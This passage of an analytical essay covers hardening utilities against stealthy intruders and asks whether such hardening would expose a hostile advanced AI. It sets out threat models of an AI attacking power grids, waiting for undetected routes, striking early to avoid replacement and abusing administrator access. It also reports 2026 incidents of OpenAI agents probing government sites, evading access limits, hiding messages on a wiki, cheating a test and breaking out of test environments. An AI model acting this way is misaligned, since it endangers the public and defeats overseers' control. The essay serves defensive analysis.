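| Active hunting | Footholds that the hunters find and remove | Intruders already inside |
| Decoys | Nothing | Anyone who touches them |

CISA and its partners explain how the measures work but give no figures for how much each one helps. Much of the available evidence comes from one exercise and one set of real attacks. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes the exercise, in which a red team spent about three months attacking an American critical infrastructure organisation at its request. The real attacks took place in Poland on 29 December 2025, when hackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms and two combined heat and power plants. The main accounts are the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team, and its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29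 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, which covers the second heat and power plant. Both the red team and the hackers in Poland combined valid accounts and built-in tools with software of their own.

### Approved programs and approved uses

Allowlisting stops most malware from running, but it usually permits the built-in tools that intruders want. The agencies therefore recommend choosing a small set of administrative tools, logging their use in detail, and either blocking all others or raising an alert when they are used. They also recommend limiting who may use each tool and where. An ordinary office worker, for example, does not need to open a command window.

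These limits ease the base-rate problem because they leave fewer innocent events to cause false alerts. Suppose they cut the administrative events a detector has to check in the earlier example from 10 million a day to 100,000, while the intruder still causes 20. The same detector would then raise 100 false alerts a day instead of 10,000, and the share of alerts that are true would rise from 0.2% to 15%.

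At the larger Polish heat plant, an allowlist, which lets only approved programs run, would have hindered the hackers only some of the time. It could have blocked the network scanners they brought in and the program they used to open a hidden channel. But it would not have stopped them from using remote desktop, their main way of moving between machines. They first logged in, as employees do, to a jump server, the machine through which staff reach the rest of the network.

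### Logins and administrator accounts

With ordinary multi-factor login, a fake sign-in page can trick someone into typing a one-time code, then pass that code to the real site. Phishing-resistant methods, such as physical security keys, prevent this because their response works only for the genuine site. They make a stolen password nearly useless by itself, though an intruder can still steal a session token.

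Every affected wind and solar farm in Poland had a VPN that accepted a password alone. CERT Polska says the industry commonly reuses accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen login may have given the hackers access to many of them. A second factor might not have kept the hackers out, because some of the VPN devices had at times contained flaws that let an attacker run code on them. The hackers reset the devices to factory settings, which erased logs that might have shown how they got in.

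The farms offer limited evidence that replacing default passwords helps. At some of them, the computers that staff use to monitor the site had a default administrator password, and the hackers logged in and destroyed the data. Where the password was different, the hackers tried to break it, failed, and left the computers undamaged. The failed attempts also created records, which made the hackers easier to detect. CERT Polska doesn't say how many sites were in each group.

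Security keys help less with automated accounts, because a program can't press a button on a key. The agencies warn that these accounts often have more privileges than they need and no second factor. In the exercise, the red team found 61 private keys in a shared folder. These files let a person or program log in without the account's password, and they gave the team full control of hundreds of servers.

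Limiting administrator accounts makes it harder for intruders to steal powerful credentials. A Windows machine may keep reusable credentials from people who have logged in to it. If a network's most powerful administrators log in to ordinary machines, an intruder on any of those machines may be able to collect credentials for the whole network. The agencies want these accounts to log in only to domain controllers. They want other administrators to work from dedicated computers through a jump server, and to receive higher privileges only when needed and for a limited time. These limits also make an administrator's login anywhere else an obvious warning sign.

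The permitted path still needs protection. At the larger Polish plant, the VPN's settings stored some users' passwords. Once the hackers were in the VPN portal, they could open the jump servers without entering another password.

### Segmentation

Segmentation limits how far an intruder can get with a stolen login. It also makes detection easier, because connections in a well-divided network should rarely fail at an internal boundary for innocent reasons.

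The exercise provides good evidence that it can hold. About two weeks after getting in, the red team controlled a domain controller and could reach nearly any Windows machine in the domain, but it never found a path to the private network where the OT devices were. The protection wasn't complete. The team reached the computer of someone who was using an alarm-monitoring screen for the OT, found the credentials and opened the screen, but had too little time left to explore further. It could also have altered data from the OT that the organisation used to make decisions.

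Many of the farms in Poland had segmented their networks, but the segmentation failed because the hackers had administrator rights on the firewalls that enforced it. They probably used those rights to obtain a VPN account with access to every segment. A flaw in an edge device is therefore especially serious when the same device separates the office network from the control systems.

The hackers reached the second heat plant through a private mobile network run by a grid company. Energy sites use such networks to communicate with the grid operator, and the industry regards them as closed to outsiders. This one let any connected device contact any other. From a wind farm's cellular router, the hackers found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password, and went through that controller into the plant's OT. CERT Polska recommends preventing devices on these networks from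 contacting each other, which would have closed this route. It found the same weakness at many Polish organisations and believes it is widespread abroad.

### Logs and hunting

The agencies recommend copying detailed logs to a separate store where nobody can change or delete the entries. This preserves evidence that an intruder could otherwise destroy, but it doesn't stop the intrusion.

The second heat plant shows how much that evidence matters. The hackers wrecked the controller they had come in through and reset the router and firewall behind it. Staff unwittingly erased more logs when they reset other controllers to get the plant running. CERT Polska needed over three months to work out what had happened. It relied partly on records held by the mobile network operator, which the hackers couldn't reach. It was also lucky that the wind farm's router ran an old version of its software that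 kept a record of logins even after a factory reset.

Logs help catch an intruder only if somebody examines them. Active hunting means searching for intruders without waiting for an alarm. In the exercise, the defenders began hunting after CISA told them about the flaw the red team had used to get in. Over several weeks they removed the team from all but four machines, and the team had to spend time rebuilding its access. The defenders also found the team on an important management server because a powerful key had been used at unusual times and for unusually long periods. A baseline worked well here, probably because the key's normal use was predictable.

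But the hunters had started with a tip, and they found much less in the Windows network than on the Linux servers. On older machines without EDR, the team went undetected for months. Even if the defenders had discovered the intrusion on the management server, they would have had to shut the server down to contain it, which would have stopped hundreds of systems.

Later in the exercise, the red team tried to attract attention with 13 conspicuous actions. The organisation's web proxy apparently blocked a 1-gigabyte upload of mock sensitive data, but the team succeeded when it sent the data in smaller pieces. When the team used a top administrator's account to run commands on several machines with PsExec, nobody reported noticing. The alert for new top-level administrators was switched off. Two of the nine employees who saw simulated ransomware on their screens reported it.

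### Decoys

A decoy is a machine, account or file that has no legitimate use. Decoys largely avoid the false-alarm problem because they see almost no innocent activity. People still access them by mistake, and defenders have to exclude scanners and other programs that routinely contact every machine. But if 50 decoys each attracted one accidental visit a year, defenders would get only about one false alarm a week.

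Decoy files stopped much of the damage at the larger Polish heat plant. Its EDR used files that set off an alert when a program began to change them. The hackers' data-destroying program, which antivirus software had not recognised, triggered this alert, and the EDR halted the destruction on more than 100 machines. The hackers tried a slightly different version the same day, but it also failed. These decoys reacted only to destruction, though, and intruders had been active in the network months earlier. A decoy account or a false password in a file might have exposed them sooner.

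#### Experiments with human attackers

The best experiments on decoys used professional red teams. Ferguson-Walter (2022), in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, summarises several that she worked on as a government researcher. In the first, the same three people attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart:

| What the attackers knew | Were there decoys? | What happened |
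|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | 83% of their exploits targeted decoys, which were 19% of the machines |
| That there were decoys | Yes | They became more cautious and changed targets, but couldn't identify the decoys |
| That there were decoys, which was false | No | They confidently mistook real machines for decoys |
| How the decoys worked, from the product's manual | Yes | They avoided alerts by using slower, older methods |

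The fourth attack supports the claim that intruders learn to be quieter in response to defences, because the team learned what triggered an alert and stopped doing it. Ferguson-Walter counts the slowdown as a success, since it gives defenders more time to find the intruder. Slowing down would hinder an intruder like Volt Typhoon less, because it could wait for years. The result also comes from a single team that had already attacked the network three times.

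A much larger experiment followed. *The Tularosa Study*, which sets out its design, reports that more than 130 professional red teamers took part, each working alone on a test network with 50 real machines. The researchers divided them into four groups, based on whether the network also had 50 decoys and whether participants were told there might be deception on it.

Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before breaking into a real machine. Of the commands that named a machine's address, 52% were aimed at decoys. Half the machines were decoys, so this is about what random choice would produce. It suggests that participants couldn't tell decoys from real machines, but not that the decoys were especially attractive. The results on stolen credentials are more relevant to living off the land. In the group with neither decoys nor a warning, 53% of participants tried to use stolen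 credentials, compared with 25% in the group with both.

Participants who received the warning targeted twice as many decoys as those who faced decoys without it. They also set off their first decoy alert sooner, after about 12 minutes on average instead of 21. One of them later thought they had wasted a lot of time looking for the deception. The dissertation *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation* re-examined the network traffic and also found that decoys work better against attackers who know about them. It suggests that the effect lasts.

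Organisations may therefore have little reason to hide that they use decoys, as long as they keep the details secret. Yet 90% prefer to keep their use secret, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, which reports on trials by Britain's NCSC. According to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics*, the trials have gone well so far, but decoys could give defenders a false sense of security.

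The participants in the Tularosa experiment had little time, faced no live defenders and suffered no consequences for making noise. Ferguson-Walter thinks the time limit probably made many of them more aggressive. A spy who fears exposure might behave more like the three-person team that had read the manual.

The number and position of the decoys matter too. An intruder who picks five machines at random has a 97% chance of touching a decoy if half the machines are decoys, but only a 23% chance if 1 in 20 is. An intruder like Volt Typhoon doesn't pick at random, though. If it follows an administrator's saved connections, it may never touch a decoy elsewhere on the network, so the defender would do better to put a false entry among those connections.

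### Sandworm at the substation

An intruder who wants to sabotage equipment eventually has to do something visible, but this can happen late in the intrusion, as it did in Sandworm's October 2022 attack on Ukraine's power supply.

Proska and colleagues, who investigated for Mandiant, couldn't determine how the hackers first got in. The earliest trace was a web shell from June 2022. The hackers later reached the server that ran the substation control system as a virtual machine, and they may have had access to the control system for up to three months. One of their files was dated 23 September, so they may have been ready more than two weeks before they acted on 10 October. That day they gave the control system a set of instructions, and its own software probably sent commands to open the substations' circuit breakers. The power went out as Russian missiles hit infrastructure across Ukraine.

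Proska and colleagues describe no alarm before the outage. Antivirus logs had recorded the hackers' scripts running on the control system, which helped investigators reconstruct the attack afterwards. But the hackers had removed other evidence, and Mandiant never recovered the commands. It used the outage and the surviving fragments to infer that the commands had opened the breakers.

Mandiant recommends strong segmentation between office networks and control systems of this kind. Here, it would also have had to protect the server hosting the virtual machine, because a firewall in front of the control system does little to stop an intruder who can reach that server and insert files directly. Good segmentation could have blocked that route or forced the hackers through a point where defenders could watch for them.

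Updating the software might also have blocked this method. The victim was running an obsolete version that accepted such instructions by default, which newer versions had not done since 2014.

Dark Reading's *Sandworm Cyberattackers Down Ukrainian Power Grid During Missile Strikes* presents using built-in tools as a way around Ukraine's increasingly sophisticated defences. That may explain Sandworm's general approach, but this victim's old software suggests that its control system was not well hardened. Proska and colleagues also give speed as a reason. Sandworm was operating in wartime, and with the control system's own tools it may have needed only two months to prepare the attack.

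### Quiet access and visible damage in Poland

The Polish attacks followed a similar course. Intruders were active at the larger heat plant between March and July 2025, mostly during business hours, and were particularly interested in machines with "scada" (a term for industrial control systems) in their names. The EDR detected a probable password theft during this period, but the intruders still copied the account database in July. Hackers were active there again late in the year, though CERT Polska couldn't fully confirm that they were the same group. The defences stopped the data-destroying program in December but hadn't prevented the earlier thefts.

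At the second heat plant, the hackers explored the network for 11 days. They twice tried and failed to log in to its firewall. Early on 29 December they stopped the controllers for a steam turbine and a water treatment system and locked them with new passwords. Staff noticed the shutdown, but because maintenance was under way, they blamed the contractor's engineers. The plant reported the event only for information, and CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. An attack with visible effects can therefore go unrecognised if they look like an ordinary fault.

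The damage was limited. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity, and customers of both heat plants kept their heating. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, a minister had said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. But CERT Polska found that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid. The larger plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, so the minister's figure may refer to them. According to The Record, the coordinated attacks were formally attributed in July 2026 to Russia's Federal Security Service, but CERT Polska did not name a culprit for the attack on the second plant.

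### Recovery and manual operation

Staff at the second heat plant began restoring it at about 7:30 a.m., while the hackers were still in the network. The staff reset the locked controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, which kept the outage short. The hackers' last recorded activity there was at about 10:10. The recovery worked even though the staff didn't know they were under attack, but it was risky because intruders who still have access may be able to stop the controllers again.

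Manual operation is a further safeguard. If staff can open valves, start pumps and close breakers with local controls that don't depend on the network, they can keep the service running even if they haven't found the intruder. Manual operation also makes a hidden foothold less valuable, because an attacker who has waited years to cause a blackout gains much less if the power is back within an hour.

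The Polish attacks also suggest where manual operation would be difficult. Substations like those at the farms usually have no staff on site, so crews would have to travel to each one, and the hackers struck at least 30 sites in one day. Some control devices needed more than a reset because the hackers had corrupted their internal software or deleted their files. In two cases they also disabled protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate the affected equipment. Running a substation without these relays could injure people or cause lasting damage. Staff also have to practise manual operation, and some modern equipment may lack adequate local controls.

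### What a utility can realistically do

CISA and its partners urge organisations to adopt as many of their recommendations as possible. That is a lot to ask of a small utility like Littleton's, because continuous hunting requires skilled staff, and detailed logs take money to store and time to read.

Old equipment makes defence harder. In the exercise, the organisation had weakened a security setting to accommodate a few legacy systems, which let the red team read hundreds of users' files. Its security staff had also warned about outdated software on a web server, but management accepted the risk. CISA argues that manufacturers should take more responsibility for security by shipping products with secure settings and no default passwords. For example, some of the Polish controllers could check whether new internal software was genuine, but the owner had to turn the feature on, and nobody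 had. Even if it had been on, a known flaw could have let the hackers bypass it.

Administrators also need the tools that defenders want to restrict. A technician repairing a failed pump at night may not be able to wait for someone to approve temporary access, so organisations make exceptions, such as the broad ones for PsExec. An emergency procedure that grants access for an hour and alerts a second person is safer than a permanent exception, but someone has to be available to receive the alert.

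Some hardening only makes intruders try another method. The red team first sent tailored phishing emails to 13 employees. One person ran two malicious files, but a security control that the team hadn't known about blocked them. The EDR also raised an alert about the phishing attempt, but nobody read it. The team then searched the organisation's internet-facing systems and found a web shell left over from an earlier security test. The organisation therefore gained little from either the block or the alert.

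For a small utility, the Polish attacks suggest starting with cheap measures that protect many devices at once. The hackers used default passwords to do much of the damage at the farms and to get into the second heat plant. Changing those passwords, using different ones at each site and preventing unrelated devices from contacting each other would have closed several of their routes. Tested backups of the controllers' programs would help even if the hackers found another way in. Decoy accounts can also be cheap, but they help only if somebody responds when one is used.

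## Would hardening critical systems force an advanced AI into the open?

Suppose an advanced AI system wants to disable a power grid. If the grid is badly defended, the first attempt may work, and people learn of the danger from the blackout. If the grid is well defended, the AI has worse choices: it can try early, while it is still less capable than it might become; try often and leave evidence each time it fails; or use crude methods that are easy to see. Proponents of this argument therefore expect at least one failed attempt, which writers on AI safety call a warning shot, while there is still time to restrict the AI or switch it off.

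The argument extends Bejtlich's point about human intruders, who have to avoid notice at every step while the defender needs only one sign. It doesn't require perfect defences. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *d* the chance that it fails and someone recognises it for what it was. The remaining attempts fail unnoticed and change nothing. If the AI keeps trying, the chance that a warning comes before a success is

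*d* / (*s* + *d*).

The figures below are invented:

| Situation | *s* | *d* | Chance that a warning comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defences | 20% | 10% | 33% |
| Strong defences | 2% | 10% | 83% |
| Strong defences, inattentive staff | 2% | 0.5% | 20% |
| Strong defences, AI waits for a quiet route | 60% | 2% | 3% |

The second row shows the strongest case for the argument. The defender is no better at noticing any one failure, but the attacker fails many more times before succeeding. In the third row, staff recognise only one in 20 of the failures they would otherwise have caught. Hardening still helps, because with weak defences their chance of a warning would be about 2%.

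Living-off-the-land intrusions suggest the reply in the last row. Volt Typhoon studied its victims before entering their networks, and investigators describe no alarm at the Ukrainian substation before Sandworm opened the breakers. An AI that prepares elsewhere, waits for a route unlikely to be detected and then makes one good attempt gives almost no warning, however strong the other defences are.

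Which row is closest to reality depends on whether defenders can close the stealthy routes, whether the AI loses anything by waiting, whether people understand the failures they see, and whether anyone acts in time.

### Closing the quiet routes

Defenders can close many of the routes that let an intruder go unnoticed, for example with phishing-resistant logins and network segmentation. But an intruder needs only one that is still open, and software vendors keep adding built-in tools that intruders can use, most recently language models that run on the victim's own machines.

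Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), in *Living Off the LLM*, tested this idea at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They imagined an attacker who controls an ordinary user's account and wants to avoid both known malware and the best-known built-in tools. Their program arrived with no harmful code. It had a model on the victim's machine write the code, then used that code to secretly delete files from a dataset for training another AI.

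This demonstration was preliminary, with no measured success rate. It was only partly living off the land, since the attacker still had to bring in a program. Oesch and colleagues also point out that the attacker can't choose the victim's model. Some models refuse harmful requests, and a trick that gets past one may fail on another. They suggest that organisations treat a model's tendency to refuse as a security feature, and versions with the refusals removed as a risk.

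*Living off the Local Model* tested the model that comes with Google's Chrome browser. In a simulation, the model had to read a password from a photograph of a desk, open an encrypted archive, find the one file that contained a login key and copy that file to another folder. It succeeded in 41 of 50 trials (82%) when given a step-by-step plan, and in 60% when given only a general goal. In two of the nine failures with a plan, it found the key but copied the wrong file. In the other seven, it misread the password and kept trying to open the archive until it ran out of allowed steps.

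The model ran on the machine itself, so it produced no network traffic for a defender to notice, and no outside provider could see the abuse and cancel the account. Microsoft Defender flagged one version of the researchers' program because it resembled a known hacking kit, but missed a smaller version.

An organisation can close this route with two Chrome settings that disable the model completely, though neither is on by default and both also remove legitimate features. Google declined to fix the weaknesses the researchers reported, because Chrome's security rules don't cover an attacker who can already run programs as the user. Closing the route is therefore up to each organisation, and a small utility may not know that the model is there.

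An advanced AI running in a distant data centre would have to send instructions into the victim's network, and that traffic may give it away. Handing the work to one of these small models inside the network would remove most of the traffic, but the small model plans badly and makes mistakes. The researchers expect the small model to improve as Google updates it for ordinary users.

### What waiting costs an AI

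State hackers can wait for years, as Volt Typhoon did, because their government will probably still exist when a war starts. An AI has less reason to expect that it can wait, because its developer may retrain it, replace it with a newer model or discover its goals, and another AI may act first.

In the earlier example from Axelrod and Iliev's model of when to use hidden access, access that is certain to last is worth 21.3. If the attacker is certain to lose it within a year, the access is worth 10.5, and the attacker does best to strike at once, even for the smallest stakes. An AI that expects to be replaced soon is in a similar position, which supports the claim that it would act early.

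But an AI that acts early may still succeed. If it already has a working route into a control system, it can attack sooner than it planned, and the attack gives a useful warning only if the hurry makes it fail or the AI settles for a small target.

An AI may also lose less by waiting than this suggests. It might expect its successor to want the same things, so being replaced would be no great loss. It might also expect people to trust AI systems with more and more authority, so that it could get better access by waiting, without breaking in. Nobody has good evidence about which of these considerations would influence a real system most. The incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 involved agents that acted immediately, but an AI that was waiting would not have appeared among them.

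### Agents on government websites

The best recent evidence on whether people notice and understand an AI's failures comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 25 September 2026 the company disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reports that they accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites, along with data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI discovered this while reviewing its agents' behaviour and found no sign that they had used SEC credentials, seen non-public information or changed anything.

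OpenAI's AI agents probed federal websites over the summer without the company's knowledge, according to Elliott and Huo (2026) in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that in one case the agents went beyond their instructions by copying public SEC information and posting it elsewhere on the internet.

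*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 17 June agents made over 200,000 requests to an Education Department website, including a basic hacking attempt that failed. The outside researchers, several from the AI research lab Transluce, told the department on 25 September, 100 days later. The department then said it had found no effect on its website or databases. Its statement did not indicate that staff had noticed the attempt in June.

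The agents seem to have been trying to answer a question about school counsellors and bullying in four states, taken from a published test of web research. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a label beginning with "oai", which suggests they came from OpenAI, though the company had not confirmed the hacking attempt when Condon wrote. Cable and colleagues also found 13 apparent attack attempts among 899 requests to Canada's national archives, but were not confident that OpenAI's agents had made them. The researchers found no case in which agents obtained information that wasn't already public.

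The researchers could reconstruct this because the agents had sent their requests through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves pages on demand. The archive served as a relay, much as hijacked routers did for Volt Typhoon. But it also kept public copies of what passed through it, so an intruder who cared about secrecy would have been unlikely to choose it.

Two days before OpenAI's announcement, the same team had published evidence of older activity in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes agents using a web security service to get around limits on their internet access, and links at least some of them to OpenAI. Other agents had used a German wiki as a message board. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the wiki's moderators began deleting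 the posts in June, but outside researchers did not explain them publicly until September.

| What the agents did | When | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sent requests through the web security service | From 6 March at the latest | 23 September |
| Posted messages on the wiki | 24 May to 22 June | Early September |
| Tried to hack the Education Department site | 17 June | 25 September |
| Broke into the AI company Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | July |

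The break-in at Hugging Face did the most harm, and its public explanation came fastest. The other activity was noisy too, and some people saw parts of it. The wiki's moderators evidently knew that the posts were unwanted, but they could delete them without knowing who wrote them. Such a failure does not count toward *d* in the formula above, because nobody has yet understood it.

One set of incidents from one company can't show how a hostile AI would behave. The agents that visited the government sites were mostly doing routine research, and nothing suggests that they wanted to harm anyone or had a reason to hide. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), even the agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to cheat on a test. The incidents also don't show that strong defences made the agents more conspicuous,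 since nobody compared their behaviour at well-defended and poorly defended sites.

They do show that a large amount of strange AI activity can go unexplained for months, even when complete records exist and the AI makes little effort to hide. But a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites researchers who found that some agents on the wiki had used anonymity tools to hide their tracks and may have tried to impersonate its administrators.

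### Acting on a warning in time

The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest recent case of an intrusion run by AI, and OpenAI had several warnings before it. Weeks earlier, agents had worked together to exploit a flaw in the company's own testing systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). A letter from Representative Casar's office says that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, but that the company let the tests continue both times. The attack began four days after the second alert. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter control of OpenAI, adds that the agents had crashed the service they were misusing, and that they found another way out after the company rebuilt it.

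Those warnings came from a monitored test environment at an AI company. A water utility that saw an equally odd alert would have less reason to suspect an AI and fewer people to investigate it. At the second Polish heat plant, staff saw the turbine controllers stop and blamed the maintenance contractor.

Speed makes the problem worse. Not For Private Gain puts the Hugging Face attack at more than 17,000 actions in a weekend, or about six a minute if that means 48 hours. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. At the same pace, agents would take three or four more actions in that time. They would take about 350 if managers spent an hour deciding whether to give the order. A utility under attack from outside cannot halt the attacker's AI this way, although it can disconnect its own machines.

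OpenAI strengthened its test environment after the break-in, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents escaped again in September. The company learned of this escape within days and paused training, whereas it had taken months to learn about the government websites. Better monitoring is a likely reason for the faster detection. But this is a single comparison, and it leaves out any escapes the company still hasn't noticed.

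### How an AI differs from a state hacking team

Each step also costs an AI much less than it costs a human team. In Canale's trials of models that read security alerts, one call to a model cost at most 0.9 cents. At that price, 1,000 extra steps would cost an intruder $9, or $900 with a model 100 times as expensive. A human team would need days or weeks of skilled work for the same steps.

Ransomware crews often pass up a quieter method because it is slow and tedious, which is one of the main reasons hardening makes human attackers noisy. An AI that can work through a tedious route with little effort has less reason to avoid it, so it should choose the quietest route more consistently than people do. Each step on a watched network still carries some risk of detection, however little effort it takes.

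Knowledge of administrative tools also favours the AI. The leading language models have learned from public documentation on a huge range of products, so they don't need months of training before working on an unfamiliar one. At first they lack information about the particular network, such as which account usually runs the backups and who works at night. An AI would have to gather this information much as Volt Typhoon did, and some of that work leaves traces.

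An AI could also attack many more places at once. Volt Typhoon's operators typed many of their commands by hand, whereas copies of an AI can work in parallel as long as somebody, perhaps unknowingly, supplies the computers. But the more footholds an intruder holds, the more likely it is that at least one will be discovered. If each has a 1% chance of discovery in a year and the chances are independent, the chance of losing at least one is about 10% with 10 footholds and 87% with 200.

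Discovering one intrusion can also endanger an attacker's others, as the discovery at the Port of Houston did for Volt Typhoon. Copies of the same model probably share habits, perhaps more than members of a hacking team do, so a defender who learns to recognise one copy might be able to find others. An AI that understood this might hold only a few footholds or vary its methods.

Mistakes are the hardest thing to compare. When the researchers gave Chrome's small model several functions to choose from, it picked the right one and used it correctly 92% of the time. When none of the functions suited the request, it should have done nothing, but it invented a plausible action a quarter of the time. On a real network, such an action could be a login or a search that no administrator would have made. The leading models are far more capable, but even at a low error rate, mistakes add up over a long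 intrusion. At one conspicuous mistake per 1,000 actions, an intrusion as long as the one at Hugging Face would contain about 17 of them.

People make such mistakes too. For example, a member of Black Basta logged in to a computer while an employee was using it. A state team can learn to avoid these mistakes by rehearsing, and an AI could do the same on a copy of the target's software. The agents that sent 200,000 requests to one website may have been careless because nobody had penalised noise, so they are weak evidence of how an AI with a reason to be careful would behave.

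### When the AI is the administrator

The AI discussed so far is an outsider, but an organisation may also deploy one to run its network and give it a valid account. Defences at the edge of the network don't stop such a system, because it doesn't have to break in or steal a password. It may already be allowed to reach the machines that an intruder would spend months looking for.

Misuse is also harder to detect when the administrator is an AI. Routine automated programs already do many things that would look suspicious from anyone else. But a backup program does the same thing every night, whereas an AI administrator's work changes with every request. If it does something harmful, investigators also have to work out whether it misunderstood an instruction, followed one from an intruder or acted on aims of its own.

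Hardening everything else could make an AI administrator's position more valuable, as it did for employees at the port of Rotterdam. A hostile AI would have more to gain from behaving well until someone gave it that job. Human hackers would also have more reason to steal the AI's credentials or trick it into helping them.

The organisation does have one advantage over a defender looking for a stolen login, because it knows that the account belongs to an AI and what work it has assigned. It can therefore compare each action with a specific request, which is a much tighter baseline than a person's habits. If somebody asked the AI to install an update on three servers, a login to a fourth needs an explanation. Oesch and colleagues recommend recording every request to a model and every response, and giving the model only the tools it needs. They were writing about models that an intruder might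 abuse, but the same records would help here, provided the AI can't alter them.

Limits on what the AI can do alone are more reliable than detection. Suppose it makes 10,000 changes a day and staff have time to review 50. If they choose at random, a single harmful change has a 0.5% chance of being reviewed. But if only 40 of the changes would be hard to undo, such as deleting a backup or opening a breaker, staff can review each of those before allowing it. This works only if the list of actions that need approval includes the right ones and staff read what they approve. A series of reversible changes can still do harm if nobody reverses them in time.

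The limits also have to cover credentials the AI might find. According to Condon, the OpenAI agents on the Education Department site found "developer keys" for accessing government data, although they gathered only public information. An AI administrator with a carefully restricted account could also find private keys like those CISA's red team found in a shared folder.

### What AI gives defenders

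AI can read far more logs than an analyst can, but it is still poor at detecting the use of stolen credentials. It may help more with finding weaknesses, where false alarms are much less of a problem because a default password, an unused account or a path between the office network and the pumps is either present or absent. An AI could search for these continually at little cost.

Defenders can also use AI to attack their own systems before an intruder does. OpenAI says its strongest models now continually test the environment that contains its training runs. A network's owner can give its AI complete diagrams and settings, while an intruder has to discover these bit by bit and risks being noticed. Operators of control systems should run these tests on a copy, because a mistaken command on the real network could stop a pump.

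Finding a weakness is quicker than fixing it. Replacing an old controller may require money, a spare part and a planned shutdown, and an attacker's AI may find the same flaw before any of these is available. The testing system also needs wide access and produces a detailed list of ways to break in, so it has to be among the organisation's best-protected systems.

### The strongest case for hardening

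Hardening may help most against AI systems that are not yet capable enough to avoid detection. Today's agents make conspicuous mistakes, and their successors will probably improve gradually. The first clumsy system that tries to disable a weakly defended network may succeed, but if the network is hardened so that only an extremely capable system can disable it, several weaker ones may try and fail first. Their failures would warn developers about faults similar to those in the most capable system, even if that system would never have revealed itself. The warning would be useful only if developers corrected the underlying fault, because an AI that had merely learned to hide it would give no further warnings.

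Delay is valuable even if nobody notices the attempts. In the first example, reducing the chance of success from 20% to 2% raises the average number of attempts needed from 5 to 50. At one attempt a month, the average time to success rises from five months to more than four years. In that time, the developer may replace the model, the utility may find the foothold during routine maintenance, and researchers may get better at recognising what an AI is trying to do.

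Hardening also makes attacks more difficult in ways that extra computing power doesn't overcome. An AI may be able to take thousands of extra steps, but each one is another chance to touch a decoy, misjudge what is normal on that network or leave a record on a machine it doesn't control. Regular rebuilds and password changes force it to regain access. It could avoid these problems by attacking fewer places, but that would also leave fewer places in danger.

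The most dependable benefit of hardening is that attacks do less damage. Segmentation, tested backups and manual controls limit the harm whoever the attacker is, so a town may keep its water even if an AI gets in undetected.
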